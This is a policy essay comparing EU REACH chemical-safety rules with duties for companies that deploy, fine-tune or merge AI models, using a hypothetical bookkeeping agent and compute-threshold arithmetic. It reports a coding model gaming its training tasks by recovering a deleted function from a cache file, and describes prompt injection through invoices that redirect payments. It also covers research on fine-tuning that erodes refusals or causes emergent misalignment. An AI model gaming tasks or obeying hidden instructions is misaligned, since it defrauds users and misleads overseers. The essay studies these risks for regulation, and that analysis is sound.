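The workshop without extraction has several options. It can meet the supplier's conditions by installing extraction. It can ask the supplier to cover its use, or buy from another supplier whose scenario covers that use. It can switch to a different product, or to a process that releases less vapour, such as dipping. Or it can write its own chemical safety report, which will succeed only if it finds conditions that bring the ratio below 1.

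ECHA describes the trade-offs of each choice. Adopting the supplier's conditions gives certainty, but the equipment can be expensive and the conditions may be stricter than the job needs. A substitute takes time to test and may have its own risks. Writing a report lets a firm keep its process secret, but the firm needs someone who knows how to write one. In its later guide to these reports, ECHA says it is generally better to have the supplier cover the use.

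When a supplier receives such a request for a registered substance, Article 37(3) requires it to assess the use before its next delivery, if the user asked at least a month ahead, or within a month of the request, whichever is later.

If the supplier concludes that the use is unsafe, it must give its reasons in writing to the user and to ECHA without delay, and it may not keep supplying the user unless it includes those reasons with the safety information. A manufacturer or importer must also record the use in its registration. The use then becomes one the supplier "advises against".

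A supplier can advise against a use, but the user can still buy the substance and carry on if its own report shows that the risk is under control. ECHA's *How to prepare a downstream user chemical safety report* (2015) gives the example of a factory that coats articles by dipping them, which its supplier advises against. The supplier presumably had open tanks in mind, but the factory uses a closed system that workers operate remotely, and its own assessment found that exposure is low. Under REACH, the user's knowledge of its equipment can therefore outweigh the supplier's knowledge of the chemical, provided that the user documents its reasoning.

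### Six exemptions

A user outside the supplier's conditions doesn't always have to write a report. Article 37(4) exempts it in six cases:

- The supplier doesn't have to provide a safety data sheet.
- The supplier doesn't have to write a chemical safety report.
- The user uses less than one tonne a year in total.
- The user applies, or recommends to customers, conditions that include at least those in the supplier's scenario.
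- The mixture contains so little of the substance that it falls below the concentration limits in Article 14(2) of REACH.
- The user is using the substance to develop a product or process, and controls the risks as worker protection and environmental law require.

Scaling falls under the fourth exemption, because a user who scales correctly is treating its conditions as equivalent to the supplier's. The small-quantity exemption removes the report, but under Article 37(6) the user must still consider its uses and apply whatever measures are needed to control the risks. ECHA counts stored stock towards the one-tonne limit, along with the amounts for every use and from every supplier.

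The exemption that applies when a supplier doesn't need a safety report would have a large effect in AI, because it makes the user's duty depend on the supplier's. Among providers of general-purpose models, the AI Act requires risk assessment only from those whose models have systemic risk. If lawmakers copied the exemption word for word into the rules for these models, the bookkeeping company would have to do an assessment under those rules only if its base model had systemic risk, however much money its agent could move.

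### Writing one's own report

reachonline.eu's *Annex XII* divides the user's assessment into three steps. The user first develops exposure scenarios for the uses that the supplier didn't cover. It then decides whether the supplier's hazard information is adequate, and improves it if not. Finally, it compares exposure with the safe level for each new scenario. If the ratio is too high, the user changes the conditions or gathers better data, then repeats the assessment until it can show adequate control.

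The user saves most of its effort in the second step. If it considers the supplier's hazard assessment appropriate, it can reuse the results, including the safe level, and say so in its report. The workshop in the example would use the figure of 50 mg/m³ and would not have to test the solvent's toxicity. The user also has to assess only the uses that the supplier left out.

ECHA warns that the supplier's hazard information may not fit a particular use, because a substance's hazard can change, for example if the substance reacts or takes a different physical form. A user who thinks the information is wrong or incomplete must correct or complete it. If this would require tests on vertebrate animals, the user must first send ECHA a proposal. While waiting for the results, the user must record the precautions it is taking.

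ECHA describes several ways to write the report. The easiest is to put one's own figures into the supplier's scenario with a recalculation tool. This uses much the same arithmetic as scaling, but the user may go beyond the supplier's limits as long as the ratio stays below 1. The workshop at 0.8 could therefore justify its eight hours this way even if its supplier had offered no scaling. A user can also borrow a scenario from its trade association, with exposure estimates included, if it stays within the stated limits. Trade associations were still developing this option in 2015. The hardest way is to build a scenario from scratch. ECHA thinks an ordinary health and safety practitioner would usually be competent to use the two easier ways.

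The report must contain a declaration that the user has implemented the measures at its own site and passed on the relevant ones to its customers. The user keeps the report up to date and available but doesn't send it to ECHA. National inspectors may ask to see it.

### Telling ECHA, and by when

A downstream user must send ECHA a short notice under Article 38 if it has to write its own report, or if it relies on the exemption for small quantities or for product development. The notice contains the user's name, the substance, the supplier, a brief description of the use and its conditions, and any proposal for animal tests. The user must also tell ECHA if it classifies the hazards of a substance differently from its supplier.

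A firm need not tell ECHA about an unassessed use of less than a tonne if that use is part of a larger total. In ECHA's example, a firm uses 5 tonnes of a substance, including 0.8 tonnes for spraying that the supplier hasn't assessed. It must write a safety report but need not tell ECHA. Oddly, a firm that uses 0.8 tonnes in total, all for the same spraying, must tell ECHA but need not write a report.

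Under Article 39, a downstream user has 6 months from receiving a safety data sheet with a registration number to send any notice to ECHA. It has 12 months from the same date to meet its duties under Article 37, either by adopting the supplier's conditions or by finishing its own report. ECHA therefore learns that a user intends to write a report before the report is due. The 12-month period gives firms time to buy and install equipment, but other worker safety laws apply throughout.

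Few users have sent a notice. ECHA's *Overview on downstream user reports* counts 1,132 notices from 422 companies and other legal entities between May 2011 and December 2018. In 968 of them, the user announced a safety report. Users could evidently give more than one reason for sending a notice. The most common, given 1,076 times, was that the supplier had not covered the use even after the user had described it. Users also cited the burden of communicating through the supply chain (183 times), confidentiality (44) and the supplier's advice against the use (32).

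Users whose suppliers agreed to such requests had no reason to send a notice, so the notices don't show that suppliers usually refuse. The low total could mean that suppliers' scenarios cover nearly every use, or that many users never compared their own use with them. Only inspections can show which is true.

### An exposure scenario for a model

A model developer could write a similar document that states the conditions under which it tested its model and found the risks acceptable. The table compares an invented scenario of this kind with what the bookkeeping company does.

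| Condition | The developer's scenario | The bookkeeping agent |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Adults who read each answer | Businesses that see a weekly summary |
| Tools | Web search | Mailbox, accounts, bank payments |
| Autonomy | One answer at a time | Runs all night without approval |
| Filters | On both inputs and outputs | On outputs only |
| Monitoring | Someone reviews logs daily | Someone reviews logs after a complaint |
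| Languages | English and Chinese | Dutch and Polish |
| Domains | General questions | Bookkeeping and payments |

The company's use differs from the scenario on every line, but some differences matter more than others. With a bank account attached, a mistake produces a payment rather than a wrong sentence in a chat that a person may notice. The mailbox also adds "users" who aren't on the customer list, because anyone who can send the client an invoice can put text in front of the model. A fraudster might hide an instruction to change the account number in an invoice.

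This use may change the hazard as well as the exposure, even though the weights are the ones the developer tested, so the developer's results may not tell the company what it needs to know. A model that refuses to help with fraud when a person asks may still obey an instruction hidden in one of the many attachments it processes overnight. Nobody has measured that tendency, because it appears only when the model has access to a mailbox. ECHA's warning about changes of physical form is a better comparison than the workshop's longer hours. A safety assessment of a metal block gives little information about the risk of breathing the metal as dust, although the substance is the same.

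Scaling would be even harder to transfer to AI models. The workshop could double its hours and halve the remaining vapour because both effects were known and neither altered the other. ECHA requires the conditions used for scaling to be independent of each other. A simple proportional calculation also often holds only for small changes, and it can't handle a condition that differs in kind, such as whether a mixture is a liquid or a gas. The tools given to a model differ in kind, and there is no formula yet for how much extra monitoring would offset access to a bank account. Autonomy and filters aren't independent, since an agent that works all night has more chances to hit on wording that a filter misses. Human approval probably gets weaker as the number of requests rises, because people start to click "yes" without reading.

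Users could still compare conditions without a formula. Giving an agent fewer tools, or requiring approval for more of its actions, would normally be at least as strict as what the developer assessed, which is roughly the test in Article 37(4)(d). But any additional tool would put a company outside the scenario, and nearly every agent has some tool of its own. A developer could reduce this problem if it described tools by what they can do, such as reading data, changing a company's records or spending money. A scenario for "agents that read email but cannot send it or make payments" would cover many products from companies the developer had never heard of.

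### What the bookkeeping company could do

The easiest option would be to follow the developer's conditions where they matter most, by taking away the agent's access to the bank and having it prepare payments for the client to approve. This change might take an afternoon, whereas a workshop has to buy and install an extraction system, but the change would remove part of what the company is selling. The company could also change the process so that an ordinary program matches each invoice to an order and makes the payment, and the model only reads the invoice. Switching to a model whose developer had assessed payment tools would be slower, and might take as long as the six months that DoorDash mentioned.

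Asking the developer to cover the use would be the weakest option. REACH puts pressure on chemical suppliers by requiring them to deal with a pending request before the next delivery. The bookkeeping company already has the weights and needs no further delivery. The developer may not even know that the company exists. If it judged the use unsafe, it could publish its reasons, but it could not send them with a delivery.

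The company's remaining option is to do its own assessment, which could follow the steps of Annex XII. It would describe how its agent works and reuse the developer's results that don't depend on the new tools, such as tests of whether the model gives instructions for making weapons. Then it would test for the risks the tools add. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that it sends the agent 100 invoices containing hidden instructions and the agent follows the instructions in six. The company adds a rule that a person must approve any payment to a new account, repeats the test and finds that none of the hidden instructions succeeds.

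A chemical assessor would now divide by the safe level, but the company has no such figure. Even if none of 100 independent trials fails, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3% at the 95% confidence level. A company that handles thousands of invoices a week might find that unacceptable, and a determined fraudster won't stick to the 100 tricks in the test. The exercise would still be worthwhile, because the company found a fault that the developer could not have found and repaired it cheaply without evaluating the whole model again.

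The deadlines would need to be shorter. A year makes sense for a factory that has to order equipment, but a company can switch off a software tool at once and may replace its model within the year. A rule for AI could require the comparison before a new product goes into service and allow a short period for products already running. A trade association for accounting software could also write one tested scenario for agents that handle invoices, as chemical trade associations have tried to do, so that each small company would only have to check that it stayed within the scenario's limits.

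### Can anyone specify safe conditions for a general-purpose model?

Developers of open-weight models already publish some conditions of use in model cards, the documents that accompany a release. Meta's card for Llama 3.1, from July 2024, names eight supported languages. Meta strongly discourages developers from using the model for conversation in other languages without adding their own fine-tuning and controls, because the model may not meet Meta's safety and helpfulness thresholds in those languages. This is very close to a "use advised against" under REACH. The advice is based on a stated limit of the model, and a downstream company can still go beyond that limit if it takes responsibility.

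The same card is much vaguer about tools. Meta makes developers responsible for connecting the model to the services they choose. It tells them to define a clear policy and check those services for security, and expects them to add safeguards when they build agents. The bookkeeping company would find it hard to fall short of these requirements or to confirm that it had met them, because the card sets no condition as specific as "four hours with 90% extraction".

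OpenAI's August 2025 model card for its open-weight gpt-oss models also mixes specific and general conditions. OpenAI says that companies should not show users the model's chain of thought (the working text it produces before an answer) without filtering or summarising it. It also says that some companies will need extra safeguards to match the protections in its own products, but leaves them to decide which. Both developers are specific about what they could observe in the model itself, but general about anything that depends on the customer's system.

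One objection to going further is that a general-purpose model has too many uses to list. REACH faces a milder form of this problem. Suppliers describe typical conditions of use, and users outside those conditions do the remaining assessment. A developer could likewise assess a few common arrangements, such as a customer support chatbot or a coding agent in a sealed environment, and state that it had assessed nothing else. Everyone else would then have to assess their own use, and with general-purpose models that could be most users. The scheme is tolerable for chemicals partly because few users are meant to fall outside the suppliers' conditions.

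The lack of a safe level is a harder problem, though REACH has some experience with this too. Some substances, including certain carcinogens and irritants, have no threshold below which assessors can call exposure harmless. For these, ECHA asks for a qualitative argument that the conditions are adequate, drawing on the substance's official hazard classification. Almost every assessment of a model would also be qualitative, but assessors would have no agreed classification of hazards to use. Two competent assessors could disagree about the bookkeeping agent, and an inspector would have little basis for deciding which was right.

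OpenAI used a different approach for the most serious risks. Before releasing gpt-oss, it fine-tuned the larger model to see how capable a malicious person could make it in biology and cybersecurity, and concluded that even this version stayed below its threshold for high capability. This is like assessing a pure chemical with the extraction switched off. ECHA recommends something similar where it works. If exposure would stay below the limits even for the undiluted substance over a long shift, the supplier can write a broad scenario with few restrictions. This approach suits open weights well because it doesn't rely on users to keep any safeguard in place. However, it works only for dangers the developer thought to test, and only if the result is reassuring. It doesn't cover the bookkeeping company's use of the model for invoices, for example.

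Conditions of safe use seem feasible for particular kinds of deployment, but not for a general-purpose model as a whole. Even for particular deployments, developers would have to write conditions precise enough for users to compare with their own. Chemical suppliers have struggled to do this, even with units and formulas. ECHA admitted in 2015 that safety data sheets and exposure scenarios did not always contain the necessary information or express it precisely enough. It also reports that inspectors in one EU-wide project did not check whether the safe-use information was correct, clear or useful.

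A developer might also protect itself by writing a very narrow scenario, for example by supporting only chat in English and advising against everything else. REACH partly addresses this problem by requiring a supplier that refuses a use on safety grounds to assess it first and then give its reasons. A similar rule for AI would require developers to mark each excluded use as either untested or tested and found unsafe. The bookkeeping company needs to know which applies to payment tools, because an untested use calls for an assessment, while a finding that the use is unsafe gives the company reason to look for another design.

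## Quantity as a trigger: tonnes of chemical and units of compute

The bookkeeping company did not change its model's weights. When a company does, lawmakers have to decide how large a change should trigger duties. For questions of this kind, REACH relies mainly on tonnes of a substance per year, and the AI Act relies mainly on training compute.

### One tonne, ten tonnes

A company that makes or imports a substance has to register it once it handles one tonne a year. At 10 tonnes it must also write a chemical safety report, which is the source of the exposure scenarios that users receive. Testing requirements also increase with volume. At one tonne the registrant supplies basic data, such as whether the substance irritates skin or causes mutations in bacteria. At 100 tonnes the required data include 90-day animal studies. The last registration deadline passed in May 2018, according to REACHReady's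 *Guidance for Downstream Users* (2019), and since then suppliers handling more than one tonne a year have not been allowed to sell a substance without registering it.

REACH's preamble justifies these tiers by saying that volume gives "an indication of the potential for exposure of man and the environment". This is sensible, because a company can't release more solvent than it has. Companies that sell more can also generally better afford testing. A €100,000 set of tests would cost €100 a tonne for a company selling 1,000 tonnes and €100,000 a tonne for a company selling one. Inspectors can also check tonnage against invoices and customs records.

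However, tonnage does not measure toxicity. The EU's eight-hour average workplace limit is 241 mg per cubic metre of air for butyl acetate and 0.0002 mg for beryllium, a metal whose dust scars the lungs. One kilogram of beryllium dust could therefore contaminate as much air to the legal limit as about 1,200 tonnes of butyl acetate. That kilogram is a thousandth of the amount that requires registration under REACH, while 1,200 tonnes falls in the highest band. In practice, most beryllium stays locked in solid metal, so the real difference in exposure depends on which materials people grind.

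The thresholds also apply to each company separately, so ten importers that each bring in 900 kg of the same substance can put nine tonnes on the market without a registration.

REACH makes up for some of this with rules that depend on hazard. Companies handling a tonne or more of a substance known to cause cancer, mutations or reproductive harm had to register it by 2010, eight years before the deadline for other substances in small volumes. Safety data sheets, bans and the requirement to get permission to use certain substances of very high concern have no minimum tonnage. But a supplier of nine tonnes of a very toxic substance doesn't have to write a safety report, so its customers receive no exposure scenario and don't have to write a report either.

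### The arithmetic of one-third

Tonnage is a proxy for exposure, whereas lawmakers use training compute as a proxy for what a model can do, which in chemical terms is closer to hazard. The nearest counterpart to tonnage would be a model's reach, or how many people use it. The Joint Research Centre (2025), the European Commission's science service, has published six outside studies on general-purpose models, including one on reach. Compute also doesn't set the kind of ceiling that makes tonnage useful, because people can copy the file from a small training run any number of times, and the size of the run doesn't limit how much the model's behaviour changes.

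A common estimate of training compute is:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A token is a word or a piece of one. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text, this gives:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

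The Commission's one-third line for anyone who modifies this model is therefore 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Now suppose a hospital fine-tunes all the parameters on 10 million tokens of its own letters to patients:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10⁶) = 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

The threshold is 500,000 times the compute used in the hospital's run. If a chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the hospital's run would take one chip about three hours, and reaching the threshold would take a thousand chips two months. Training a low-rank adapter instead would save only about a third of the compute, because every token must still pass through the frozen weights.

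The number of parameters appears in both calculations and cancels out, so the threshold works out to 5 trillion tokens, a third of the number used to train the original model. The European Commission chose a relative threshold because the same amount of new data takes more compute on a large model than on a small one, and a fixed limit would therefore treat the two differently.

A relative threshold can treat the same additional training differently depending on the base model. Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens and that of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion. A company that trains each on another trillion tokens passes the threshold with Llama 2 but stays far below it with Llama 3. The exempt amount also grows with the base model's training compute. Someone who modifies a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP could use 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP without reaching the threshold,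 while a new model trained with that much would count as having systemic risk. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) puts the doubling time of frontier training compute at about six months, so this exemption could grow quickly. It also notes that regulators depend on developers to report their own compute.

Modifiers who know less about their base model face a stricter limit. If the hospital could neither learn nor estimate how much compute went into its base model, the fallback of 3.3 × 10²² FLOP would apply, which is 63 times lower than the limit it would otherwise face. An original developer that publishes its token count helps modifiers estimate the compute and avoid the fallback.

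A company might train a model further every few months, staying under the one-third threshold each time. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Orrick, notes that the guidelines don't say whether such steps count together. The Commission's consultation draft partly addressed this by also treating a modifier as a provider if the original training and the modification together first crossed 10²⁵ FLOP. Hacker and Holweg's *The regulation of fine-tuning* welcomed this rule, which would have stopped companies from dividing the work among themselves to avoid the rules for systemic risk. The final guidelines' section on modifiers leaves it out. REACH is clearer because it counts tonnes per company and per calendar year.

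### A coding model above the line

At least one modifier seems to have far exceeded the Commission's threshold. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company took Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 and continued its general training on a large dataset, mostly of code. It then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts programming tasks and training favours the attempts that score well. A Cursor executive said the base model accounted for roughly 25% of the total compute, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). On that figure, Cursor used about three times the base model's compute, or nine times the threshold. For the next version, Composer 2.5, Cursor's product page *Composer* gives the added share as 85%, or 5.7 times the base.

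These are the company's own percentages, and it has not published a total in FLOP, but a rough one can be estimated from Moonshot's figures. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters but uses 32 billion per token, and Moonshot reported training on about 30 trillion tokens over two stages. That gives around 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the base and, with the percentages above, about 2.3 × 10²⁵ for Composer 2 as a whole. If regulators count both companies' training, Composer 2 is above the level at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk, although its base is not.

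It is unclear how Cursor counted its compute. Much of the compute in reinforcement learning goes to generating attempts, which a regulator might count differently from updates to the weights. But even if only a tenth of Cursor's compute on Composer 2.5 counted, it would exceed half the compute used to train the base model.

It is also unclear whether a coding model counts as general-purpose. Before the guidelines came out, the Commission's AI Office suggested that a model capable only of coding was too narrow to qualify. Hacker and Holweg disagree, because code runs hospitals, banks and weapons, and a model that can write all of it can perform a very wide range of tasks. Composer 2 can also answer questions and write plans, so it is hard to call it narrow. Composer 2 is probably a documented case above the compute threshold, but no public ruling appears to have settled whether Cursor is legally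 a provider.

The Commission expected modifications on this scale to change a model in ways its original developer couldn't foresee, and Cursor's experience fits that expectation. *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that Cursor's model found increasingly sophisticated ways round its training tasks. Asked to rebuild a deleted function, it once recovered the function's signature from a leftover cache file. Cursor caught this with monitoring tools. So the threshold identifies modifiers who have something to assess and the means to assess it.

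### The American thresholds

American lawmakers have also relied on compute. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. Anyone who fine-tuned such a model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of over $10 million, would have become a developer with duties of their own. That amount of compute is nearly a third of 10²⁶, so for a model just inside the law the two approaches set almost the same threshold. A model fine-tuned with less compute would have been a "derivative", and the original developer would have remained responsible for taking care that it caused no catastrophe. Newsom objected that rules for only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security.

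SB 53, the California law that followed, took effect in January 2026. It keeps the 10²⁶ figure but adds together the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, so a company's small changes to its own model count toward the threshold. But the law covers only those who use, or intend to use, that much compute themselves, so a company that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model for a few thousand dollars is probably not covered. Developers who are covered must publish a new transparency report for a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model, but the law doesn't set a numerical threshold for "substantially modified".

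New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, addressed distillation more fully. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million, and any model distilled from one of these if the compute cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after agreeing amendments that would bring it closer to SB 53.

On the rough estimate above, Composer 2 would have fallen below all the American thresholds, and the hospital would be far below them. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), existing thresholds also ignore inference, the compute a model uses while answering. The paper cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on ways to reach frontier abilities while staying below a training threshold, such as fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models and spending more compute on each answer.

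### Small training runs that change safety

Experiments since 2023 show that training like the hospital's can affect a model's safety. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained Llama-2-7b-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo on ordinary data sets of instructions and answers, including Alpaca, which has about 52,000 short examples of everyday tasks. They then gave each model 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 score the replies. After training on Alpaca, the rate of fully harmful replies rose from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama and from under 6% to over 30% for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

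At 200 tokens an example, Alpaca comes to about 10 million tokens, while a third of Llama 2's training would be about 670 billion tokens. Both models are long obsolete, and these rates may not carry over to current ones. The experiment still matters for a trigger because the modifier did nothing that looked dangerous and used almost no compute. People who deliberately remove a model's safeguards can also do it with little compute.

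In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant answering requests for code with insecure code and not mentioning the flaws. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming. It gave answers such as praise for enslaving humans, or dangerous advice, about 20% of the time on eight selected questions and about 6% of the time on a wider set chosen in advance. The original model gave no such answers to the eight questions.

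In a control experiment, the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class, and training on the same kind of flawed code produced no such effect. The affected model still refused many harmful requests, so a test of refusals alone could have missed the change.

Other groups reproduced the effect in smaller models. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless sports tips. Up to 40% of the models' answers were misaligned, and in one 14-billion-parameter model an adapter of width one was enough to produce the effect. In January 2026 *Nature* published an extended version of the original study, which reports misaligned answers in up to half of cases. The training data in these experiments were bad in a way a careful reviewer might notice, unlike the Alpaca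 data in Qi and colleagues' experiment. The hospital's letters would be more like Alpaca, unless the file contained poor advice.

Damage can also be specific to a field. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) sets out an audit record for a fine-tuned model whose rate of recommending urgent care fell from 29.0% to 10.8%. Intervening in a single layer brought the rate back up to 22.6%. The record lists the fall as evidence that the update might be a substantial modification under the AI Act, but the Act's definition sets no numerical threshold for comparison.

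Some defences against emergent misalignment need little data. OpenAI researchers found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that a few hundred harmless examples could restore an affected model's good behaviour. Kaczér and colleagues, in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment* (2025), compared ways to limit the effect during training, such as mixing in ordinary examples or penalising drift from the original model. These methods help a modifier who knows there may be a problem.

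A safeguard built in by the original developer protects people even when the modifier takes no precautions. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered dangerous biological material out of a model's training data. The resulting gap in its knowledge persisted through up to 300 million tokens of later training on that subject, which is impressive compared with earlier safeguards. But for the 70-billion-parameter model, 300 million tokens is about 1/17,000 of the one-third line, so a determined modifier could train on far more and still stay below it.

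### Other possible triggers

If a small run can matter but most small runs are harmless, compute must be combined with another test. Williams and colleagues propose that a trigger should track risk, be easy to measure and hard to game, and not cover too many people. They list more than a dozen candidates, none of which meets all these conditions. The table applies several of the candidates to Composer 2 and to the insecure-code experiment. It also includes Hacker and Holweg's combined test and a test of behaviour.

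| Trigger | Composer 2 | Insecure-code run | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute above a third of the original | Covered | Missed | Cheap changes can be dangerous |
| Cost above a fixed sum | Probably covered | Missed | Developers can stop just below it |
| Any fine-tuning | Covered | Covered | Takes in huge numbers of harmless changes |
| Size of the modifier | Depends on the cut-off | Missed if a small group does it | Small firms can cause large harm |
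| Dangerous type of data | Probably missed | Depends on the list | Data are hard to classify |
| Gain in capability | Covered | Probably missed | Requires tests after the change |
| Change in behaviour | Covered | Depends on the questions | Tests find only what they look for |
| Compute or a scan of consequences | Covered | Covered if the scan flags the data | Relies on the modifier's foresight |

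A rule based on the type of data would resemble REACH's special treatment of carcinogens. It could cover anyone who fine-tunes on material about biological weapons, however little they use. Williams and colleagues doubt that anyone can draw a clear line between such material and general biology. Context also matters more for data than for chemicals. A chemist can identify a carcinogen without knowing why the customer ordered it, but in the insecure-code experiment, similar code was harmful or harmless depending on the request that came before it.

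Some of the candidates concern the base model instead of the change. A rule might apply only to people who modify very large models, or models whose original developer cannot monitor modifications. The second condition would reward people for choosing models with better controls. It would also cover nearly everyone who modifies open weights, which Williams and colleagues acknowledge could look like a penalty on open source.

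Another possible trigger is a rise in the compute used to run the model. This would catch some of the changes that *Beyond Training* describes. A modifier can teach a model to reason at greater length with little training, and the extra compute is then used only when people run the model. But longer answers are often no better, and researchers have not established how reliably inference compute predicts ability.

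Williams and colleagues favour combining two tests in any future rules. A modifier would be covered after using a large amount of compute, perhaps 10% of the threshold that brings original developers into the rules, or if there was reason to believe the change had raised risk to an unacceptable level. If the threshold were 10²⁵ FLOP, 10% would be 10²⁴ FLOP, about half the one-third threshold in the 70-billion-parameter example. They admit that the risk test leaves the modifier with a difficult judgement.

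### Compute plus a scan of consequences

Hacker and Holweg's similar proposal would keep the one-third test and add "consequence scanning", a structured look at what could go wrong. They take this from failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method that ranks possible failures by severity, likely frequency and ease of detection. A modifier who failed either test would normally become a provider. Minor fine-tuning would usually pass, so the proposal is less sweeping than Endal and colleagues' summary suggests.

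In their view, fine-tuning a model on well-curated industrial data would generally raise no concern. Fine-tuning on news reports might, because the model could start accusing real people of crimes. Connecting a model to an ordinary company archive would be acceptable, but connecting it to the files of a nuclear oversight agency probably wouldn't be. If a maintenance assistant relied on an out-of-date manual and a worker got hurt, they would leave the matter to liability law, because the fault would lie in the choice of manual, not in the model.

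The scan takes little effort and would catch some changes that the compute test misses, but it relies on people predicting consequences from the data and the purpose. Hacker and Holweg cite emergent misalignment as a reason to distrust compute, but the same research also casts doubt on such predictions. Nobody scanning the Alpaca examples in 2023 would have expected them to weaken a model's refusals. The hospital could scan its letters in good faith, find nothing wrong, and still release a model that sends fewer people to the emergency department.

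Hacker and Holweg also discuss a stricter approach that treats every fine-tune as potentially substantial until tests show that its risks have not materially changed. They reject it as too burdensome for small firms. But they want modifiers to test their models in context, and original developers to keep the base version available so that others can trace where a fault began.

### Measuring the change itself

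A regulator could instead compare the two models directly. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Joint Research Centre, sets out two ways to do this.

In their preferred method, testers score the original and modified models in four areas of ability and add up the differences to get the distance between them. If the original scores 5, 4, 6 and 3 and the modified model scores 5, 4, 7.5 and 3.5, the distance is 2. A later change that raises the third score to 8 increases the distance to 2.5. Repeated small changes in the same direction therefore add up, which would solve the problem Orrick raised about the compute test.

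Their other method compares answers to individual multiple-choice questions. Two models can both get 80% right while making different mistakes, so it measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

If two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly, they are expected to agree on about 65% of the questions. If they actually agree on 90%, κ is about 0.71. A κ of 1 would mean identical answers.

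Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the scores because general-purpose models are defined by broad ability. But they note that a model can keep its abilities while its tendencies change, and they leave measuring tendencies to later work. That omission is serious here because the models in Qi and colleagues' experiment and the insecure-code experiment changed mainly in their tendencies. A trigger based only on ability could miss both changes.

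The study sets no threshold, leaving that choice to policymakers. It also finds no existing way to predict how much a given amount of fine-tuning will change a model's behaviour, and suggests experiments to look for a relationship. Toxicologists can usually plot harm against dose, and REACH's safe levels depend on such data. Modifiers have no such curve yet, which may be a better argument against a pure compute rule than any particular experiment. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) argues that proposals of this kind measure the intervention or the behaviour without first defining the model being modified.

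Behavioural tests need little compute, which weakens the objection that they would be too expensive. Suppose the original developer published 330 safety questions with its own results, and every modifier had to rerun them. At 500 tokens a question, this would take about 2.3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP on the 70-billion-parameter model, or around half a per cent of the hospital's small fine-tuning run. That many questions would be enough to detect a fall in refusals from 95% to 90% with reasonable confidence. Grading the answers would cost more, but another model can do much of it.

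A modifier could train its model to pass a published list of questions, so regulators would have to keep some unpublished. A general list would probably not cover when a patient with chest pain should call an ambulance, so the hospital would have to write those questions itself and run them on the base model before it started training.

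## Mixtures and merged models

The hospital has to compare its fine-tuned model with only one base model. A merged model has several parent models, often made by people who have never been in contact, and each parent may have passed its own tests. Suppose a software company wants an assistant for Italian pharmacies. It downloads three fine-tunes of the same open-weight model and merges them in a few minutes. A university trained the first on medical questions, a student trained the second on arithmetic problems, and a start-up trained the third on Italian conversations.

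The company then has to decide how much it can infer about the merged model from whatever tests the three authors ran. Formulators face the same question with every new mixture, and European law gives them rules for answering it.

### From ingredients to a safety data sheet

A formulator begins with its suppliers' safety data sheets and any exposure scenarios attached to them. The European Chemicals Agency tells recipients to compare this information with their own and resolve any discrepancies. Some ingredients, such as pigment pastes, are mixtures, and their sheets may list only some of their components.

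The formulator then classifies its product under the CLP Regulation, the EU's 2008 law on classification, labelling and packaging. The classification determines the warnings on the label. CLP gives three methods in order of preference:

- Use reliable test data on the mixture itself.
- If there are none, infer the classification from similar mixtures that someone has tested, for example when the product is a diluted version of one of them.
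- Otherwise, calculate the classification from the ingredients.

For health hazards, formulators usually end up calculating, because CLP allows new animal tests only when no alternative gives adequate information.

Finally, the formulator writes its own safety data sheet, in an official language of each country where it sells the product. The sheet has 16 sections, covering topics such as composition, first aid and disposal. Even a mixture that isn't classified as hazardous may need a sheet if it contains certain hazardous substances above set limits and a business customer asks for one.

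### Adding up toxic doses

CLP provides a formula for acute toxicity, the harm from a single dose or a brief exposure. Each ingredient has an acute toxicity estimate (ATE), which for swallowing is roughly the dose that kills half of a group of test animals, in milligrams per kilogram of body weight. A lower ATE means a more toxic substance. If C is an ingredient's percentage of the mixture:

100 ÷ ATEmix = sum of (Ci ÷ ATEi)

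Take a cleaning product that contains 20% of an ingredient with an ATE of 100 mg/kg and is otherwise harmless:

100 ÷ ATEmix = 20 ÷ 100 = 0.2, so ATEmix = 500 mg/kg

The pure ingredient is in category 3 for swallowing, which covers ATEs above 50 and up to 300 mg/kg. Its label has a skull and crossbones and the words "toxic if swallowed". The cleaning product is in category 4, which runs up to 2,000 mg/kg, so its label has an exclamation mark and "harmful if swallowed". Diluting the ingredient to a fifth of its concentration makes the toxic dose five times larger, as expected if only the amount of that ingredient matters.

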